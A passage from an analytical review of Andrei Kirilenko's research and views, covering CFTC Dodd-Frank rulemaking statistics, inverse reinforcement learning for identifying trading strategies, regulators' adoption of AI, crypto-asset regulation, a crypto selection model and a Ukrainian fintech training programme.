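The authors interpret this order as a strategy to establish how the agency would regulate before taking on the harder argument over whom it would regulate. The order is well documented, but the motive is an inference. An agency in a hurry might also start with the rules it can write fastest and leave a definition of several hundred pages for later.

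A simple regression shows how the proposals changed over time. The authors relate each proposal's length to one variable, "early", which equals one if the CFTC issued the proposal within 400 days of the Act and zero otherwise:

length in words = 21,034 − 12,702 × early

Later proposals, for which early is zero, average 21,034 words, and early ones average 12,702 fewer, or about 8,300. The gap is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But timing accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in length, so an individual proposal could be far from its group's average.

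Early proposals also used more "litigious" language, measured by counting words from a dictionary of legal terms. About 57 percent of them had an above-median share of such words, compared with 31 percent of later ones. The measure is less specific to litigation than its name suggests. The dictionary includes "tort" and "testimony", but its most frequent words in the proposals were "contract", "will", "rule" and "shall", which any rule would contain.

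To study how long proposals take to become final, the authors use survival models, which medical researchers developed to analyse how long patients live. Unlike a simple average, these models can also use proposals that were still pending when the data ended.

The clearest result concerns a proposal's focus, meaning how far it concentrates on a few topics. The authors take the share of the text that the topic model assigns to each of 25 topics, square the shares and add them up to get *H*. They then rescale the sum so that it runs from zero to one:

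focus = (*H* − 1/25) / (1 − 1/25)

The focus score is 1 for a proposal on a single topic, about 0.48 for one divided equally between two topics, and 0 for one spread evenly over all 25. In the model that also accounts for the average features of the comments, the coefficient on focus is 1.221. If two otherwise similar pending proposals differed in focus by one standard deviation (0.267), the more focused one was about 39 percent more likely to become final at any given moment, since exp(1.221 × 0.267) is about 1.39.

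Rules that drew longer comment letters took longer to complete, and the CFTC made fewer changes to them. The size of the first effect is unclear. The variable is labelled as the logarithm of the word count, in which case doubling the length of the letters would make almost no difference to a rule's speed. If the variable is actually the plain word count, the effect is large. The number of comments had no detectable association with either speed or the amount of change.

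Rules tended to be completed faster when banks and other sellers of financial services sent focused letters. The pattern was weaker for letters from individuals and could more easily be chance. Early proposals changed roughly 60 to 70 percent more than later ones before becoming final, measured by the distance between topic mixtures, even after accounting for the comments. The authors suggest that the agency learned from its early experience to write proposals that needed fewer changes.

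These results are in tension with the 2013 article's complaint that rules are slow to update. The CFTC issued nearly three-quarters of its proposals within a year of the Act and finalised a similar share within two years of proposing them. Mankad and colleagues count this as evidence against "ossification", the theory that procedure has slowed US rulemaking. A crisis and an order from Congress probably sped up the process. Regulation AT had neither, and the CFTC abandoned it after almost five years.

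### Identifying a trader's strategy

Before the CFTC proposed Regulation AT, Kirilenko had worked on a way to learn about trading algorithms without reading their source code. In *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification* (Yang, Qiao and colleagues, 2015), he and four co-authors try to infer what a trader wants from the trader's orders.

Kirilenko's Flash Crash research sorted accounts with simple statistics, such as how much they traded and how large a position they held at the end of the day. When Yang and colleagues applied those rules to a month of E-mini records, only four of the ten largest accounts kept the same label throughout. An account could be labeled a high-frequency trader on Monday and an "opportunistic" trader on Tuesday because it ended Tuesday just over a threshold.

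Their alternative is a machine learning method called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the program learns which actions earn the most of it. The inverse method starts with observed actions and estimates the reward that would make them sensible. If a trader buys whenever buy orders outnumber sell orders, but stops once it holds a certain amount, it presumably values both the expected price rise and a small inventory.

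To keep the problem manageable, the model uses five variables. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different distances from the current price, and the fifth is the trader's own position. Each can be high, neutral or low, which gives 3⁵, or 243, possible states. In each state, the trader can place or cancel an order at various prices, or trade immediately.

Many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because every action is then equally good for the trader. An older, linear method chooses the reward that gives the observed actions the largest advantage over the alternatives. The new method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumes similar states have similar rewards. It looks for the most probable reward given the orders, and it allows for traders who do not always act the same way in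 the same state.

The authors tested both methods on the ten largest accounts. They cut each account's activity into 80 two-hour samples, estimated a reward for each sample, and trained a classifier to tell the accounts apart two at a time. With the Gaussian process, the classifier picked the right account 96.5 percent of the time on average. With the linear method it managed 60.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. (The paper's conclusion puts the improvement at 6 percent, which does not match its own tables.)

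The test was easier than the 96.5 percent figure suggests. Choosing between two accounts is much simpler than finding one among the 10,000 or so that trade the E-mini on a typical day. The samples also overlapped, because each morning and each afternoon supplied two windows that shared an hour. The authors split the samples at random, so the classifier would often have trained on some of the trading it was later tested on. The linear method had the same advantage and still did badly, so the comparison between the two methods is more reliable than the 96.5 percent figure.

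Recognising an account is also different from knowing its strategy. The researchers had no true labels for the traders' strategies. They grouped accounts by estimated reward, named the groups using the older statistical rules, and judged the results from charts of volume and closing positions. Campbell-Verduyn and Lenglet (2025) argue in *Beyond the hype* that regulatory technology generally favours what can be calculated over judgement, and that it tends to reproduce existing practices while promising to transform them. Naming the groups by the older rules is a small example of this. A new method that takes its categories from the old one can sort accounts more consistently, but it is poorly suited to revealing that the categories are wrong.

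Supervisors could still use the method to flag accounts whose behaviour had suddenly changed, or to find unknown accounts that behaved like a known manipulator. It might also help establish intent in layering cases, because an estimated reward is a guess about what the trader was after, though a court would want stronger evidence.

Yang and colleagues also propose giving simulated traders the estimated rewards and observing how they interact in a stressed market. This use fits Kirilenko's diagnosis best, because it tests algorithms together. It would work on AI models that nobody can interpret, because it needs only their orders. It is doubtful, however, that rewards estimated from an ordinary month would apply in a crisis. Calm trading contains little information about market conditions that have not yet occurred, which are the ones a regulator most wants to simulate.

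### How far regulators have adopted AI

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms and markets, is among the more ambitious supervisors. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, said in the speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that legislation would never keep up with technology. PYMNTS's *FCA Boss Warns AI is Moving Faster Than The Law* (2026) dates the speech to 24 June. Rathi described a plan to use agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence, as a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets. The FCA receives a billion rows of data a day, and Rathi wants to combine this with supervisors' judgement to tackle market abuse faster.

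This comes close to the continuous checks by regulators' "bots" that Kirilenko and Lo imagined, but Rathi said only that the FCA was "exploring" it. The agency's plans for 2026/27 are more routine. Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation* reports that they include a tool to speed up the authorisation of firms and generative AI to review documents, and that people will still make the decisions. The Mills Review, which the FCA's board commissioned, has since recommended that the agency adopt an "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model", as International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* reports.

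Most regulators have not got that far. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 130 central banks and other financial authorities for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026. The centre is in the same business school as Kirilenko's but is separate from it, and the findings are not his. Of the authorities surveyed, 48 percent were still exploring AI or not using it at all, 33 percent were running pilots and 18 percent were scaling up. Only 2 percent had reached the most advanced stage, according to National Technology News' *AI adoption by financial regulators lagging, report finds*. Among financial firms, 40 percent were in the top two stages, twice the share of regulators.

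Supervision was the regulators' main use for AI. About 31 percent were piloting or using it to watch markets and detect misconduct, 27 percent to supervise controls on money laundering, and 25 percent for consumer protection. The figures are self-reported and combine small trials with working systems. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance also found that 63 percent of regulators had difficulty measuring the value of the AI they had deployed.

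When asked what held them back, 48 percent of respondents cited a lack of training, 47 percent a lack of talent, 46 percent the availability and quality of data, and 45 percent their technology. S&P Global considers data the main obstacle, because supervisors generally lack the detailed, real-time records that firms have. Kirilenko's method depended on the CFTC's E-mini records, so a supervisor without comparable data could not use it, even if it hired more data scientists.

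## Fintech, crypto assets and AI: his views at Imperial and Cambridge

When Kirilenko moved to Imperial in 2015, his public remarks broadened from automated trading to fintech, the technology used to provide financial services. In an undated essay for Imperial's website, written when his centre was new, he called fintech the most important trend in finance. He argued that advances in computing, automation and communications had made technology central to payments, trading, clearing and regulatory compliance. He also described Britain's fintech sector as more flexible and adaptable than its competitors.

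The essay introduces a new research centre to the public. It gives no figures for the comparison with other countries and does not explain whether the flexibility comes from British firms, their workers or the rules they follow. The distinction matters because Kirilenko and Lo argued in 2013 that firms with the lightest regulatory burden gained most from automation. A country that attracted fintech firms with lighter rules would offer them the same advantage.

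### The 2018 remarks on crypto assets

A crypto asset is a digital asset recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Bitcoin is the best known. Raconteur's special report *Cryptocurrencies* (21 June 2018) quotes the economist Nouriel Roubini, who called bitcoin and its rivals the "biggest bubble in human history" and compared them to the 17th-century Dutch tulip craze. Kirilenko replied that financial markets have always had booms and busts, especially when people invent new assets.

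The two views overlap. A boom can be normal for a new asset and still ruin people who buy at the peak, and Kirilenko did not deny that prices were too high. A year later he cited an estimate that about two-thirds of the crypto assets sold in initial coin offerings, in which a project sells new tokens to the public, failed within 120 days. He disagreed with Roubini mainly about the survivors, which he expected to become useful.

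In a second article, from 3 July 2018, Raconteur asked how crypto assets might shed their association with crime. Kirilenko gave two scenarios. In the bad one, hackers break into a very large global bank, and people can no longer claim that banks are safer than crypto. In the good one, crypto becomes a regulated asset class and attracts serious investors. He thought crypto assets had a high probability of long-term success because so much programming talent was entering the field.

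The bad scenario would damage the reputation of banks without making crypto any safer. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent transfer, but someone whose bitcoin is stolen usually has nobody who can reverse the theft. Events have moved towards the good scenario. In January 2024 the SEC approved funds that hold bitcoin and trade on US stock exchanges, which opened the asset to investors who would never have used a crypto exchange.

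Kirilenko also pointed out that anyone can see the balances on a public blockchain, though not the owners' names, and can build profiles of accounts and link them. This resembles his work on E-mini traders, which required the CFTC's confidential records. A study by the analytics firm Elliptic and a US think tank, cited by Raconteur, provides some evidence that the approach works. It traced more than 500,000 bitcoins and identified 102 criminal entities. But customers of a crypto exchange often trade with one another on the exchange's own books, and those trades are not recorded on the blockchain.

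### Regulating activities instead of assets

Kirilenko (2019) gave his fullest statement on crypto regulation in *On Crypto Assets*, an October 2019 policy note for a European network of central bankers, regulators and academics. He argues that crypto assets most resemble commodities. Physical commodities are financially useful when people can store and deliver them easily, which is true of gold but much less so of electricity. Digital records are easier to store and deliver than either, but anyone can copy them. Blockchain solves this problem by making a digital object scarce.

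He then applies the US Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC enforces. One of its categories covers any occurrence that is beyond the control of the parties to a contract and has economic consequences. Kirilenko thinks bitcoin fits this category well, though it might also belong with metals and energy. He concludes that the existing definition is broad enough for regulating crypto assets.

This seems inconsistent with the 2013 complaint about outdated statutes. The two positions are compatible if an old law can have good definitions but bad rules. However, a definition broad enough to include rainfall gives a regulator little guidance. In 2019 the CFTC had full powers over bitcoin futures but only limited powers over the exchanges where people bought bitcoin itself. As Kirilenko explains in the same note, many tokens are also investment schemes for funding software, so they look more like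 shares than gold.

Before regulators write any rules, Kirilenko wants them to identify which feature of a crypto asset concerns them, what has gone wrong in the market, and which of their mandates applies. A regulator worried about money laundering would look at how encryption hides identities, while one worried about payments would look at transfers that bypass intermediaries. The mandate might be monetary policy, financial stability, payments, consumer protection or orderly markets, and each would lead to different rules.

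His main recommendation is to regulate activities, such as issuance, brokerage and custody, rather than specific assets. A firm that holds bitcoin for its clients would then have to keep it separate from its own money, just as a firm that holds tokens or shares would. This is close to platform neutrality, because the rule still applies when the technology changes. It works less well where nobody in particular performs the activity, as with bitcoin, which has no issuer to regulate.

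Kirilenko adds that regulation might become much lighter because many crypto systems verify every transaction without relying on trust in any participant. This is the weakest part of the note, because a blockchain can check that a payment is valid but not that a custodian is honest. When the crypto exchange FTX failed in November 2022, it could not return billions of dollars to its customers, though the blockchains kept working. The failure supports regulating custody, as he proposes, and is evidence against lighter regulation.

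The note also covers central bank digital currencies, digital forms of a country's official money. About a dozen regulators had asked Kirilenko for his views on crypto assets, and on these currencies in particular. He advised countries to study the idea seriously if a global platform such as Amazon, Alibaba, Google or Facebook operated in their economy, because such platforms could use digital money that kept pace with their computing power. He said other countries need not worry about it. Taken literally, this advice exempts very few countries, since Google and Facebook operate almost everywhere.

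### A model of how investors choose crypto assets

The policy note summarises a model that Kirilenko built with Silvia Bartolucci, a researcher at Imperial. Bartolucci and Kirilenko (2020), in *A model of the optimal selection of crypto assets*, ask which kinds of crypto asset investors will adopt. They give each asset two fixed scores between 0 and 1. Security (*s*) measures how well its cryptography resists theft from outside. Stability (*ξ*, the Greek letter xi) measures how well its governance and network resist abuse from within. High and low scores produce four classes:

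| Class | Security | Stability | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central bank digital currency | High | High | Official money in digital form |
| Stablecoin | Low | High | A coin pegged to other assets, such as dollars |
| Cryptocurrency | High | Low | A decentralised coin, such as bitcoin |
| Crypto token | Low | Low | A claim on a project or service, built on an existing blockchain |

Each asset also has a probability of adoption (*a*) and an expected return (*r*), and both change over time. Investors use an imaginary app that shows each of them two assets chosen at random. Suppose an investor proposes to switch from asset *i* to asset *j*. The switch would lower the adoption probability of *i* by a fixed step, 0.1 in the simulations, and raise that of *j* by the same amount. The app multiplies each asset's adoption probability by its expected return, adds up the results to get a market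 total *R*, and works out how the switch would change it. It then calculates the probability of recommending the switch:

P = 1 / [(1 + exp(β₀Δ*R*)) × (1 + exp(β₁Δ*s*)) × (1 + exp(β₂Δ*ξ*))]

Here Δ*R* is the total before the switch minus the total after it, while Δ*s* and Δ*ξ* are the scores of *i* minus those of *j*. A negative difference means the switch is an improvement, which raises P. The three β weights describe how much the investor cares about returns, security and stability. An investor with a negative weight on security or stability prefers risky assets. The investor draws a random number between 0 and 1 and switches if P is larger.

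An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A token has security 0.3, stability 0.2 and an expected return of 0.10. A stablecoin has security 0.4, stability 0.8 and an expected return of 0.04. Each has an adoption probability of 0.5. For a switch from the token to the stablecoin:

Δ*R* = (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04) − (0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.04) = 0.006

Δ*s* = 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

Δ*ξ* = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

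With all three weights equal to 1, P is 0.499 × 0.525 × 0.646, or about 0.17. The opposite switch has a probability of about 0.08, so this investor is twice as likely to move towards the stablecoin as away from it. If the weights on security and stability are −2 instead, the probabilities become 0.05 and 0.21, and the investor is four times as likely to move towards the token.

After each round the app updates the expected returns. An asset's return rises by the amount its adoption probability falls, and falls by the amount it rises. The app then adds random noise with a variance of 1/*ξ*. If the switch in the example went ahead, the token's return would rise from 0.10 to 0.20 before noise. But the token's noise has a standard deviation of about 2.2, far larger than that change of 0.1. The returns therefore show which assets are volatile, but they do not resemble returns in any real market.

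In simulations with 300 assets and all weights equal to 1, central bank digital currencies and stablecoins were the most likely to be adopted. When investors hardly cared about security or stability, every class had about a 50 percent chance of adoption. When investors liked risk, cryptocurrencies and tokens were the most likely to be adopted. Investors who cared only about security favoured central bank digital currencies and cryptocurrencies.

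These results follow closely from the assumptions. Central bank currencies win among cautious investors because Bartolucci and Kirilenko gave them high scores on both features and defined caution as a preference for high scores. They report that similar equations give similar results, but this does not test whether the scores are right. The stablecoin class includes coins that have no collateral and rely on an algorithm to adjust supply. One of these, TerraUSD, collapsed in May 2022. Bartolucci and Kirilenko acknowledge that assets within a class can differ widely.

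A less predictable result comes from mixing investors. The authors compared a population of cautious and risk-loving investors with one in which everybody had the average attitude, which was cautious. Tokens did better in the mixed population. (The paper gives tokens an adoption probability of about 0.8 in the mixed case and 1 in the uniform case, which contradicts its own text. The figures make sense as probabilities of *not* being adopted.)

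### What the model offers a regulator

The result for mixed investors is the most useful one for a regulator. Even if a survey shows that the average investor is cautious, a minority who like risky tokens can keep them from disappearing.

Another simulation is relevant to minimum standards. It compared a market in which security and stability scores were spread evenly with one in which high scores were more common. Investors' weights on security and stability had to rise from 1 to 3.65 for the evenly spread market to produce the same pattern of adoption. In this model, improving the assets on sale can have the same effect on adoption as making investors much more cautious. The paper does not draw this policy lesson, and it states that its classification is mainly for modelling "rather than legal or regulatory purposes".

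How much regulators can improve a crypto asset's stability depends on how stability is defined, and the definition changed between an earlier draft and the published paper. The draft, *A Model of the Optimal Selection of Crypto Assets* (Bartolucci and Kirilenko, 2019), tied stability mainly to governance and legal recourse, which the law can improve directly. The published version puts more weight on technical attacks on the network, which financial regulators have less influence over.

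The app draws on other people's choices less than its description suggests. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Kirilenko presented the model at an online Cambridge event on 18 January 2021 and compared it to Amazon and Tripadvisor, which filter products using earlier recommendations. Popularity usually helps a product on those sites, but in the simulations it slightly hurts an asset, because rising adoption lowers the expected return and makes the next switch towards that asset less likely. The authors allow for a version in which step size depends on how many people have adopted the asset, but they keep step size constant.

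The model also assumes that the app is honest and knows every asset's true scores. Real investors do not know how secure an asset is or whether the adviser earns a commission for recommending it, and consumer protection exists to solve these problems. The 2013 principle of continuous audits would apply naturally to such an app. The number of assets is also fixed, so none can fail during a simulation, although Kirilenko expects most real ones to fail. The paper does not examine what happens to a market when one app advises everybody. The losses of August 2007, when many funds relied on similar models, suggest that this could be dangerous.

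### Ukraine's financial sector

Kirilenko returned to crypto assets in 2022, when he led a training programme for Ukraine's central bank, the National Bank of Ukraine (NBU), that began on 25 July. He comes from Mariupol, where his 85-year-old mother died during Russia's invasion. The bank's *NBU and Cambridge Judge Business School Launch Unique Training Program* describes the programme as part of its fintech strategy to 2025. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Helping Ukraine's reconstruction* (2022), Kirilenko said he hoped the programme's overview of digital technologies and "inclusive principles" would serve as a foundation for rebuilding the financial sector after the war.

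Cambridge Judge Business School's *Rebuilding Ukraine's financial sector* (2022) describes how about 50 people from Ukrainian finance studied digital trends, data protection and behavioural change, then split into five groups to draft plans for the sector. They combined the plans into one strategy and presented it to the central bank, the securities regulator, the digital ministry and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The participants wrote the strategy, so it is not evidence of Kirilenko's own views.

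In December 2022 he said that cryptocurrencies were "already proving vital in the daily lives of Ukrainians", who used them to pay for soldiers' supplies and children's medicine, and that they would remain crucial. He gave no figures for how many people did this. In 2019 he wrote that physical businesses such as grocery shops would do fine without crypto assets. War can explain the difference, because people need another way to pay when fighting disrupts the usual ones, but it also makes Ukraine a poor guide to what countries at peace need.

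Participants in the programme discussed a draft plan for the e-hryvnia, a digital version of Ukraine's currency, and the central bank published a detailed concept in November 2022. Kirilenko and several participants also joined the securities regulator's advisory group on virtual assets, which was working on the legal rules.

### Talks on AI

Kirilenko's views on AI since 2015 are much harder to establish. He was due to give a keynote called "The intersection of technology, finance and regulation" at a London conference on AI in capital markets on 2 March 2017, but Newsweek's *Delegate Brochure* (2017) gives only the title. The provisional programme for the previous day lists a talk by Lo on an updated version of Murphy's Law, also without a summary.

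On 8 October 2019, Kirilenko opened a Cambridge conference in London whose title raised the question of whether AI in finance was "just another bubble". Cambridge Judge Business School's *AI/ML in Finance* (2019) records that he had ten minutes to introduce how AI and machine learning were influencing the industry, and later chaired a session on how people and AI can work together. In their description of that session, the organisers call for better explanations of how machines reach decisions, but they do not attribute this view to him.

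The press coverage listed on his Cambridge profile ends in February 2023. The coverage from 2020 onwards is about Ukraine and the crypto model, and none of the headlines mentions AI. The titles of his talks don't indicate whether he would agree with Danielsson that supervisors should stop demanding explainable models.
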